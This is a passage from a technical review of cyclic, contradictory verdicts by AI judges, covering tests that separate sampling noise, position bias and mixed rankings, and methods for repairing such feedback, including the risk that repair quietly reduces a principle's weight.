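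Smaller comparisons may contain no cycles. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four models on 253 items by several measures and found no cycles. One model, Claude, beat all the others, so only the other three could have formed a cycle.

Wasson and colleagues tested more directly for contradictions about which principle matters more. They showed language models pairs of short scenarios that violated different moral principles, and asked for repeated judgments with each pair in both orders. They tested whether the choices fitted any of three models of transitive preference that allow for random variation. Often no single ranking of the principles could account for a language model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested made contradictory choices that random variation around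 one ranking could not explain.

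## Are the cycles random error or real conflict?

Neither random error nor conflict between coherent rankings can explain all the contradictions in AI judges' verdicts. In many judges, a large share comes from the order in which the judge sees the two responses. Other contradictions remain when testers repeat the comparisons and control for order, and only some of those fit a mixture of coherent rankings.

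If the cycles are random error, the judge has one ranking, and chance or the display order sometimes leads it to a wrong verdict. A developer can then fit one set of scores and treat the contradictions as noise, as Liu and colleagues do in their method for repairing cycles. If the cycles reflect real conflict, the judge draws on several rankings. It may focus on safety in one comparison and usefulness in the next, and it would be consistent if it kept to either. Fitting one set of scores then averages over a real disagreement between the rankings.

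### What each explanation predicts

A language model usually picks its answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If a judge prefers A to B with a probability of 70%, a single query gives the opposite verdict 30% of the time, but the majority of 101 queries almost never will. Cycles caused by sampling should therefore fade as a tester repeats the comparisons, except among equally good responses. Each majority there is still a coin flip, so three such responses form a cycle a quarter of the time however often the tester asks. The contradictory prices that Ford and colleagues found did not fade, even with 15 answers per question.

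Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't remove the effect of display order. Suppose a judge has no preference among A, B and C but picks whichever response comes first. If the tester always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the same cycle appears every time. The cycle disappears when the tester shows each pair in both orders and averages the results.

A cycle caused by a mixture of rankings can remain after repeating the comparisons and fixing the principle. If a judge follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. More repetition only measures these rates more precisely. Fixing the principle removes the cycle if the judge was switching between principles, but not if it was switching between readings of the same principle.

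A judge may also contradict itself consistently, for example by picking A over B, B over C and C over A, each 95% of the time. A threshold rule like the one in Tversky's experiments can produce that pattern, but noise around one ranking or a mixture of rankings cannot.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

P(A over B) is the share of comparisons between A and B in which the judge picks A. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 50%, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least 50% too, so that the majority verdicts fit a ranking. In the same case, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives an equivalent form of the strong condition, in which the better of two items beats every third item at least as often as the worse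 one does.

The last column of the table below uses the inequality from Regenwetter and colleagues. With three items, a mixture of consistent rankings can produce the rates only if P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) lies between 0 and 1.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 86% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 84% | 58% | 61% | Yes | No | Yes |
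| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No |

The second row comes from a snack experiment that Si (2026) reanalysed in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. This can happen without anyone being confused, since 39% of people may simply like the fruit snacks best. A single ranking can produce the third row if A and C are harder to compare than the other pairs, but no mixture of rankings can. In the two experiments that Si examined, differences between people explained the data better than differences in difficulty did. That result may not apply to an AI judge, because the data pooled many people and a judge is a single model.

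The simplest model of random error satisfies the strong condition. It gives each response one score, s. In every comparison the judge adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher total, so A beats B if

noise(B) − noise(A) < s(A) − s(B).

Suppose the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they don't influence one another and all follow the same distribution. The difference between two of them then has the same distribution for every pair, symmetric around zero. It follows that

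P(A over B) = F(s(A) − s(B)),

where F is the same function for every pair, equals 1/2 at zero and never falls as the gap grows. Economists call such models Fechnerian, a term that *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines in this way. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, neither gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either, and A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model is one example, and it produces the first row of the table.

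Independent random errors can still produce a lasting cycle if their distributions differ. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) illustrates this with four dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has only 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with a probability of 2/3. The rolls are independent, but some dice vary more than others. A judge that is less certain about some responses than others could form a lasting cycle in the same way.

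The dice also show that a perfect fit to a mixture of rankings doesn't prove that principles lie behind those rankings. Every roll of all four dice puts them in some order, so their results fit such a mixture perfectly even though no principle produced any of the orders.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling an answer from a language model in the usual way is equivalent to adding independent, identically distributed noise to each option's internal score. This holds only within one prompt. A judge sees each pair in a different prompt, so option A's score may change when it is compared with a different option. Contradictions that remain when the comparisons are repeated come from these changes.

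Changing the order of the options can shift a model's preferences without causing cycles. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, even though moving an option to another position could change how strongly a model preferred it. Numbers are easier to compare consistently than essays, so models may be less consistent when they judge essays.

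### How much comes from display order?

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to tell an order effect from noise by showing a judge the same two responses once in each order. If the judge picks its preferred response with probability p, whatever the order, the two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, the verdicts disagree whenever it picks the same position twice. This happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

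Four families of open-weight models compared answers to 194 prompts, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. Gemma's rate is what one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, a milder order effect or both. Repeating each comparison in the same order would help separate the two, because noise would cause just as many disagreements and a preference for one position would cause fewer. All four families date from 2024, so newer judges may do better.

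Feng and colleagues tested thirteen models, some of them newer. Each judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, with every pair in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted the fewest verdicts they would have to change to get a ranking, with ties allowed. When all six answers came from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes per question on average, and Llama 3.1 8B's needed 8.9.

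Most of these changes are needed because a judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order in which the two options are shown, not because of cycles. At least one of the two verdicts on such a pair has to change. These pairs account for 89 to 98% of the changes for every model in the study, and for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since each judge answered only once per order, some of the disagreements may be sampling noise. The totals barely moved in ten repeated runs, but totals over 650 questions would be stable even if many individual verdicts changed between runs.

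Feng and colleagues also suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Disagreements between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the incoherence, though most of it remained. Writing a rubric may also help a judge in other ways, for instance by prompting it to analyze the question first.

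Averaging the two orders fully cancels a judge's preference for one position only if that preference is equally strong for every pair. In that case, the averaged rates still depend only on the gap between two scores, so they satisfy strong transitivity. However, most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions remained after averaging, and Xu and colleagues attribute them to the criteria the judge implicitly applies.

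### One noisy ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the simple noise model directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, did four tasks with 50 items each. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair of items several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

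The test measures how far P(A over C) falls short of what strong transitivity requires, averaged over all triples. Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of queries. To estimate this shortfall, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a rising curve that converts the gap between two items' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all combinations of model and task.

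The excess remained when the researchers looked at each wording and each order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

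The controls are good but incomplete. Holding the order fixed doesn't remove a judge's preference for one position, and that preference can break strong transitivity when each item always appears before some rivals and after others. The pooled data handle this problem better because they contain both orders equally, but they mix the four wordings. The published results don't include a test that both fixes the wording and averages the two orders.

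Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, the model draws one ranking at random and chooses using its Bradley–Terry scores, or with some probability chooses by coin flip instead. The researchers held out some pairs of items and used the model to predict the choices between them. In most cases the mixture predicted these at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

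One ranking was essentially enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas, city populations and half-lives, but it needed about three for jokes. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 equally common rankings for the car dilemmas, almost the maximum the method allows. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

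The nine cases with one ranking weaken the claim that mixtures explain the contradictions, because the simple noise model failed there too. OLMo 3 7B's choices between isotopes had an excess of 7.7 points, one of the largest reported, yet the fitted mixture contained only one ranking. Something else must have caused that excess, perhaps that some pairs were harder to compare than others. The researchers compared their mixture only with single rankings whose noise depends on the gap in scores, so a model that accounts for difficulty might predict the choices as well as the mixture does, or better.

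A mixture of rankings can also arise without a conflict of values. Cities have a correct order by population, but four of the seven models each appeared to use between two and five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking put Denver 41st, while two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, put it third, almost level with New York. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A judge could be confused in the same way about whether a response is accurate, and the resulting cycle would look the same as one caused by a conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

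The best evidence for interpreting a mixture of rankings as a conflict of values comes from people. Human choices in the car dilemmas split into a group of 59% that protected children and pregnant women, one of 26% that protected doctors and executives, and a remainder of 15%. Several rankings are to be expected, since the data come from many people. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled that of the largest group.

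### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues had five models weigh seven principles against each other: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each set contained a one-sentence scenario for each principle. In a mild set, for example, a coach celebrates with the opposing team (loyalty) and a man whips his pony (physical care). The model compared all 21 pairs of scenarios in a set and said which scenario in each pair was morally worse. Each model judged 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two display orders.

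The researchers did not sample answers. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first word of its reply, so none of the contradictions they found can be sampling noise. Each set then faced three tests:

| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One order of principles, followed in every pair with a probability of at least 50% | 36 |
| One order, followed with a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
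| A mixture of orders | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. DeepSeek passed the first in nine sets and the second in none, so its judgments usually followed an order, but only weakly.

All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also passed the first test. None of the 24 sets with cycles fitted a mixture. The 47 sets that failed the mixture test also rule out the simple noise model, at least in its exact form, because every draw of the noise puts the items in some order, which makes the model a mixture too. But the mixture test is strict. Probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% fail it because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, just over the limit of 1. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, so some of the failures may be tiny.

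Swapping the positions of the two scenarios changed the ranking of principles, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In 14 cases, the model's choices fitted a consistent ranking both before and after the swap, but some of these rankings are also doubtful. In five of the 14, the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first, with 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs flipped. A choice flips when the model picks the same position both times, so position decided most of these choices. They probably fitted a ranking only because of how the pairs happened to be arranged. All five cases came from Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. The other nine were more stable and came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek.

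The study has other limits. None of the models could reason before answering, and it is hard to guess how reasoning would change the results. Wang and colleagues found that judges contradicted themselves more often when they wrote out their reasoning, but they tested older models. Each set also had only one sentence for each principle, so a cycle may come from the seven sentences rather than the principles behind them.

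### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, and the contradictions largely disappeared. Four of the five models then fitted both a single order and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed it on its own.

The average of several mixtures of rankings is always another mixture, so averaging can make failing data pass the mixture test but can never make passing data fail it. With the majority test, averaging can make failing data pass or passing data fail. In an example from the paper, one set has probabilities of 0.9 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.9 for x over z, which fits the order x, y, z. Another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs, which fits y, z, x. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

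For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's own sets. The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but its detailed results list the averaged ranking twice for that model, in both versions of the fourth severity level. Wasson and colleagues call the tidy rankings an artefact, which may be too harsh because they averaged over display orders and severity levels together. Averaging over severity levels blends answers to different questions, whereas averaging over display orders removes a known bias and may reveal an underlying preference. Averaging only the two display orders, then testing each severity level separately, would show which happened.

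A developer evaluating a judge can reasonably average its verdicts over the two presentation orders of a pair of responses, but pooling verdicts across prompts before looking for cycles can hide them.

### A test that separates the sources

Suppose a developer compares three responses, A, B and C, by asking a judge once per pair which is more honest. The judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each time choosing the response it saw first.

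The developer begins by repeating each query 100 times in the same order. A beats B 88 times, B beats C 88 times and C beats A 62 times, so the cycle is not sampling noise. Next, the developer asks another 100 times with the responses swapped:

| Pair | Wins when shown first | Wins when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| B over C | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| A over C | 92% | 38% | 65% |

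The averages fit the ranking A, B, C and even satisfy strong transitivity. Display order had created the cycle. A rate of 57.5% is just distinguishable from a coin flip with 200 verdicts per pair, but would not be with 40. Pairs whose rates still can't be distinguished from 50% should count as undecided, because equally good responses form cycles by chance.

If the cycle had survived, the size of the averages would have helped to explain it, because several readings of "honest" could produce rates of two-thirds in each direction but not rates of 90%. The developer could then give the judge the same definition of honesty for all three pairs, much as Feng and colleagues fixed a rubric, and see whether the cycle disappeared.

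The developer does the same for the other principles, again averaging both orders, and then combines the results by majority vote:

| Principle | A over B | B over C | C over A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 57.5% | 57.5% | 35% | A, B, C |
| Helpfulness | 10% | 80% | 80% | B, C, A |
| Harmlessness | 80% | 10% | 80% | C, A, B |
| Majority of principles | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 | Cycle |

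No single principle produces a cycle, so this cycle comes from combining the principles, and repeating the comparisons won't remove it. It also depends on the rule for combining them. If the developer drew a principle at random for each comparison, A would beat B only 49% of the time, as would B against C, so the verdicts would not form this cycle.

With more responses, the developer should count the triples that are consistent under every principle but cyclic after the vote. Subtracting the total number of cycles before the vote from the total after it would be misleading, because a vote can also remove cycles that one principle contains. If the judge gives an overall verdict instead, the developer also has to repeat that query and swap the order of the responses. If the overall verdicts form a cycle on a triple where neither the separate principles nor the vote does, this suggests that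 the judge is combining the principles differently from pair to pair.

The full test takes 1,800 queries for these three responses, not counting queries for the overall verdict. If the judge's provider reveals the probabilities behind each answer, one query can replace every hundred, which reduces the total to 18. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude because Anthropic did not reveal these probabilities. The shortcut also fails for judges that reason before answering, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning the judge happened to write.

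## Can incoherent feedback be repaired, and does repair help?

A program can always make incoherent feedback coherent by dropping or reversing verdicts until no cycle remains, but it is less clear whether this makes the feedback better. In most experiments, repair improved the results by a point or two or made no reliable difference. If a cycle comes from combining principles, breaking it also lets some principles overrule others.

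### Asking again

The mildest repair is to collect more verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Its verdicts on three responses will then form a cycle 9% of the time. Taking the majority of three comparisons for each pair raises its accuracy to 97.2% and lowers the cycle rate to 2.7%. This triples the number of queries and doesn't correct errors that recur in every run. If the judge favors one position, for example, the developer has to average out that preference by swapping the order of the responses.

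A developer can also show the judge its contradictions and ask it to reconsider. The revision step in Yang and colleagues' weighting method does this for criteria, with a small gain in accuracy. But the judge can restore coherence by reversing any one of the three verdicts in a cycle, even a correct one. A developer could check for this by repeating the revised comparison in a new query that omits the earlier verdicts. If the judge returns to its original choice, the revision probably only removed the contradiction.

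### Removing the fewest verdicts

A program can repair a developer's existing verdicts at almost no cost. The verdicts form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and the usual aim is to find the smallest one. Reversing the arrows in the smallest set, instead of removing them, also leaves no cycles.

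Suppose a judge picks A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D, C over D, and D over A. These verdicts form two cyclic triples, one among A, B, and D and the other among A, C, and D. The only verdict they share is D over A, so removing it breaks both, while removing any other single verdict leaves at least one. The remaining five verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D.

In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny defined the same ranking as the order that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. Verdicts that all agree with one ranking cannot form a cycle, so the verdicts that disagree with it are a feedback arc set, and Kemeny's ranking has the smallest such set. If the judge has compared every pair, and its errors are independent and equally likely (below 50%) on each, this ranking is also the most likely to be correct.

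No known method finds the smallest set quickly when there are many responses. With eight responses there are only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can check them all. For larger sets, most programs use a shortcut that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. It repeatedly moves unbeaten responses to the front and winless ones to the back. When neither kind is left, it moves the response whose wins exceed its losses by the most to the front and continues with the rest.

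The shortcut can remove more verdicts than it needs to. In the example, A and B both have two wins and one loss. If the program puts A first, it finds the ranking A, B, C, D and removes one verdict. If it puts B first, A, C and D still form a cycle, and it removes two.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues built this repair into a reinforcement learning method called Topological Consensus Rewards. The model being trained writes a group of responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. The program draws an arrow for each win and none for a tie, finds a ranking with the 1993 shortcut, and deletes the arrows that go against that ranking. A response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

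In the example with four responses, the rewards change as follows:

| Response | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | After removing "D over A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

Without the repair, A ties with B and C ties with D. The repair separates them.

The method relies on cycles to find errors. A wrong verdict between a very good and a very bad response stands out because it forms a cycle with every response ranked between them. In simulations with eight to twelve responses, 85% of the verdicts that the method removed were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations assumed that a true ranking exists and that all errors are random. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete valid verdicts when several criteria produce a genuine cycle.

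To test the method, they trained Qwen3-14B with different rewards and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Qwen3-32B supplied the verdicts for training, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Each figure for a trained model is the average of five runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Separate score for each response | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
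| Win rate, no repair | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Reversing random verdicts in cycles | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Removing random verdicts in cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The method leads the plain win rate by 1.3 points, or about two standard errors, and Elo by 0.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors. Neither lead is convincing alone, but the pattern across experiments is better evidence. The method came first on 10 of 14 measures with two base models, although some of these measures overlap. It also beat the plain win rate with each of four judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

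The HodgeRank result is a reason for caution about the repair's lead over Elo. HodgeRank removes no verdicts. When a judge has compared every pair, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. If a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same reward as the win rate once the training algorithm has standardized the rewards. Yet HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than the win rate, so a difference as large as that lead can evidently arise by chance.

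The repair also leaves many rewards unchanged. If a group contains no cycle, the program removes nothing, and the standardized rewards again match the win rate. With this judge and prompt, 6.7% of sets of four on RewardBench 2 contained a cycle. Larger groups contain cycles more often, so how many training examples the repair affects depends on group size.

Changing the judge's prompt had about as large an effect as the repair. Two of the four prompts list the same criteria, but one has the judge pick a clear winner and the other has it declare a tie whenever it is in doubt. Without repair, the model trained with the tie prompt scored 51.6 and the one trained with the clear-winner prompt scored 50.2. Repair raised the clear-winner score to 51.4. A developer can therefore try allowing more ties before deleting verdicts.

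### A test in which repair did not help

Gupta and Kumar found the smallest feedback arc set exactly, without a shortcut, and used it to rank eight summarization systems for coherence. They compared the result with people's ranking of the same systems, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

| Judge | Ranking by win rate | Ranking after exact removal |
|---|---|---|
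| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.071. The repair therefore produced a net gain of one correct pair for Llama and a net loss of one for GPT-4o mini. This is too little data to show that repair is useless. Mistral's ranking agreed with people's on only 15 of the 28 pairs, and removing cycles didn't change that.

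Gupta and Kumar explain that removing cycles barely changed the overall ranking because cycles were rare. Each system's rank depended on verdicts about 30 articles, so many random errors had already cancelled out. Topological Consensus Rewards repairs the verdicts on each prompt separately, where one error can change a response's reward. That could explain why repair helped in training but not in Gupta and Kumar's ranking, but both effects are small, so the difference may also be due to chance.

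### Cleaning a judge's training data

Developers can also remove verdicts before training a judge on them. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers of 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders. If swapping the order changed the winner, the pair counted as a tie. A program then looked for groups of answers that verdicts or ties linked in a circle, and ranked each group's answers by number of wins. It kept only the verdicts that agreed with the new ranking, about 80% of the data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and on the cleaned data.

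The share of answers in contradictory groups fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the cleaned data. These figures are much higher than the cycle rates for triples because one cycle can include most of the answers to a question, and ties count as links in both directions. Removing a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the drop depended on which verdicts the program removed.

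Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four of the roughly 650 test questions. Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied the training verdicts, had 68.0% of answers in contradictory groups, more than either version of the small model. Yet it agreed with the annotators most often, at 68.9%.

Some of the improvement in coherence may have come from reducing position bias. Whenever the order of the answers changed the winner, the two verdicts contradicted each other, so the filter removed at least one of them. The small model therefore saw fewer examples in which the winner depended on position.

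### Pooling several judges

If different judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts can cancel some errors before any repair. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGED, a method that combines verdicts and then repairs the result. It gives each arrow a weight equal to the number of judges who support the verdict minus the number who oppose it. It then looks for the feedback arc set with the smallest total weight, so it removes a two-to-one verdict more readily than a unanimous one.

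An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured the two steps separately. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and the judges chose the best one. These are the average scores of the chosen answers on five benchmarks:

| Judges | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
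| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small judges pooled | 54.9 | 56.1 |

The three small judges pooled together scored 2.1 points higher than the best of them alone, and removing cycles added another 1.2 points. The pooled small judges also beat the single large one.

The benefit of removing cycles may depend on how PGED ranks the answers. It ranks each answer by how many others it can reach through a chain of wins. In a cycle, every answer can reach every other, so they all tie, and PGED breaks the tie by list order. Counting wins would avoid most of these ties. However, a simple count of the three judges' votes scored only 53.7, so these ties don't explain the whole gain. Hu and colleagues report these averages without error margins.

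The Kemeny ranking can also combine complete rankings from several judges. Gao, Liu and colleagues (*LLMs Judge Themselves*, 2026) had six models rank one another's answers, then compared the combined rankings with the models' human rankings on Chatbot Arena. The Kemeny ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge and 0.30 for the Borda count. On a different correlation measure, another voting rule did slightly better. The correlations varied so much from question to question that the small differences between rules mean little.

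### Discarding whole questions

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, discarded whole sets of verdicts and did not change individual ones. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Twenty models answered all five versions, and a judge compared every pair of answers to each version. The questions fall into eight categories, so each category had 50 sets of verdicts, one for each version of a question. Huang and colleagues ranked the models using only the 25 sets in each category with the fewest cycles of three or four models.

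Each judge's ranking was compared with a public ranking based on people's votes, using a distance where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse. With GPT-5 as judge, the average distance was 0.056 with filtering and 0.068 without it. With the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, it was 0.070 with filtering and 0.083 without it. Filtering did not help in every category, and with GPT-5 it raised the distance on humanities questions from 0.044 to 0.061.

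The filter could help either by choosing better wordings or by dropping troublesome questions. Another version of the filter kept at most two wordings of each question, so that no question could dominate. With GPT-5, its average distance was 0.070, slightly worse than with no filter. Most of the gain with GPT-5 therefore seems to come from concentrating on certain questions. This may be a drawback if an evaluator chose the questions to cover a range of abilities, because the ranking then depends mostly on the questions that produce clear winners.

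Huang and colleagues also prove that, if errors are random and independent, a developer can recover the true ranking from about half as many sets by using only those without cycles. But the developer may have to collect and discard many others to find enough of them. Huang and colleagues caution that fewer cycles don't always mean greater accuracy.

### Does forced consistency help people?

Decision analysts have tested whether people prefer repaired versions of their own judgments. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, found that graduate students' judgments did not represent their preferences better after the intransitive ones were removed. In *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, 18 students compared cars with AHP, and an algorithm corrected their answers. Most said the corrected ranking was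 not an improvement.

Automatic correction changes answers without checking which ones the person would take back. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, therefore compared this with a version in which an analyst pointed out the most inconsistent answer and the participant could revise it or refuse. The 31 participants compared ways of travelling to an airport, which is a matter of preference, and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, which have correct answers.

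For the cities, the original ranking was closest to the truth for 20 participants, the interactively corrected one for nine, and the automatically corrected one for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that reducing inconsistency isn't worth the effort. But 13 of the 31 participants had revised nothing, either because their answers were already consistent enough or they declined. If all 13 are among the 20, then among the 18 who did revise, the interactive ranking was closest for nine, the original for seven and the automatic one for two. These results are evidence against automatic correction, but they don't show that reconsidering is useless.

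For the airport trip, participants chose which of three rankings represented them best, without knowing how the analyst had produced each one. Their choices were spread fairly evenly. For the cities, about three-quarters of those who revised preferred the interactive ranking.

Other experiments suggest that people find structured comparison useful. Cavallo and colleagues describe one in which 80% of participants changed their initial ranking after a formal analysis, mostly towards its result. In another, AHP helped people reformulate their rankings. Neither experiment shows that the new rankings were better, since people may defer to a formal method. Both are also small, and an AI judge may respond differently. They suggest asking the judge to reconsider before letting an algorithm overwrite its verdict, and testing the result against correct answers where these exist.

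### A repair can overrule a principle

In the back-pain example, helpfulness ranks the answers A, B, C, honesty ranks them B, C, A, and harmlessness ranks them C, A, B. Their majority verdicts form a cycle, and removing any one of them breaks it:

| Verdict removed | Principles that supported it | Remaining ranking | Principle with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | B, C, A | Honesty |
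| B over C | Helpfulness and honesty | C, A, B | Harmlessness |
| C over A | Honesty and harmlessness | A, B, C | Helpfulness |

Whichever verdict the program removes, the result matches one principle's complete ranking and contradicts a comparison on which the other two principles agreed. All three repairs remove a single verdict, so they tie under the Kemeny rule. A program may then break the tie arbitrarily, for example by the order in which it lists the responses. If it removes "C over A", the exercise plan with the false promise of relief within a week comes first.

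In this case, Topological Consensus Rewards would give A a reward of +1, B 0 and C −1, even though the majority preferred C to A. Without the repair, all three would get zero. Training on the repaired rewards would give the model a preference that the feedback doesn't support.

Weights make the choice less arbitrary, but the final ranking then matches that of the principle with the largest weight. If helpfulness has 45% of the weight, honesty 30% and harmlessness 25%, A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 10. A method that breaks this cycle by removing the least weight deletes "C over A" and ranks the answers A, B, C. Helpfulness alone gives the same ranking, although it has less than half of the weight.

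A developer who sees only the repaired ranking won't notice this. A record of each removed verdict and the principles that supported it would show it. For example, if honesty supported most of the removed verdicts, the repair has reduced honesty's influence without anyone deciding to reduce it. Before any repair, the developer should also check that the cycle is not just an error within one principle.

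### When the principles really conflict

If the cycle remains after that check, the developer can leave it unresolved and report a tie. In the back-pain example, a three-way tie is a fair summary, although it gives a model in training nothing to learn from that prompt. Treating all responses in a cycle as tied can also hide clear differences. Suppose a fourth answer is a slightly worse copy of A and ranks directly below A under every principle. By majority vote, A beats the copy, the copy beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All four would tie, even though A ranks above its copy under every principle.

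A partial order avoids this by keeping only the verdicts on which the principles agree. It would put A above its copy and leave the other pairs undecided. If every principle gives a complete, consistent ranking, such an order is always transitive. But a developer who needs a winner or a reward still needs another way to decide the remaining pairs. A reward model trained only on the agreed pairs will also score the undecided responses, so it will rank them by a rule that nobody chose.

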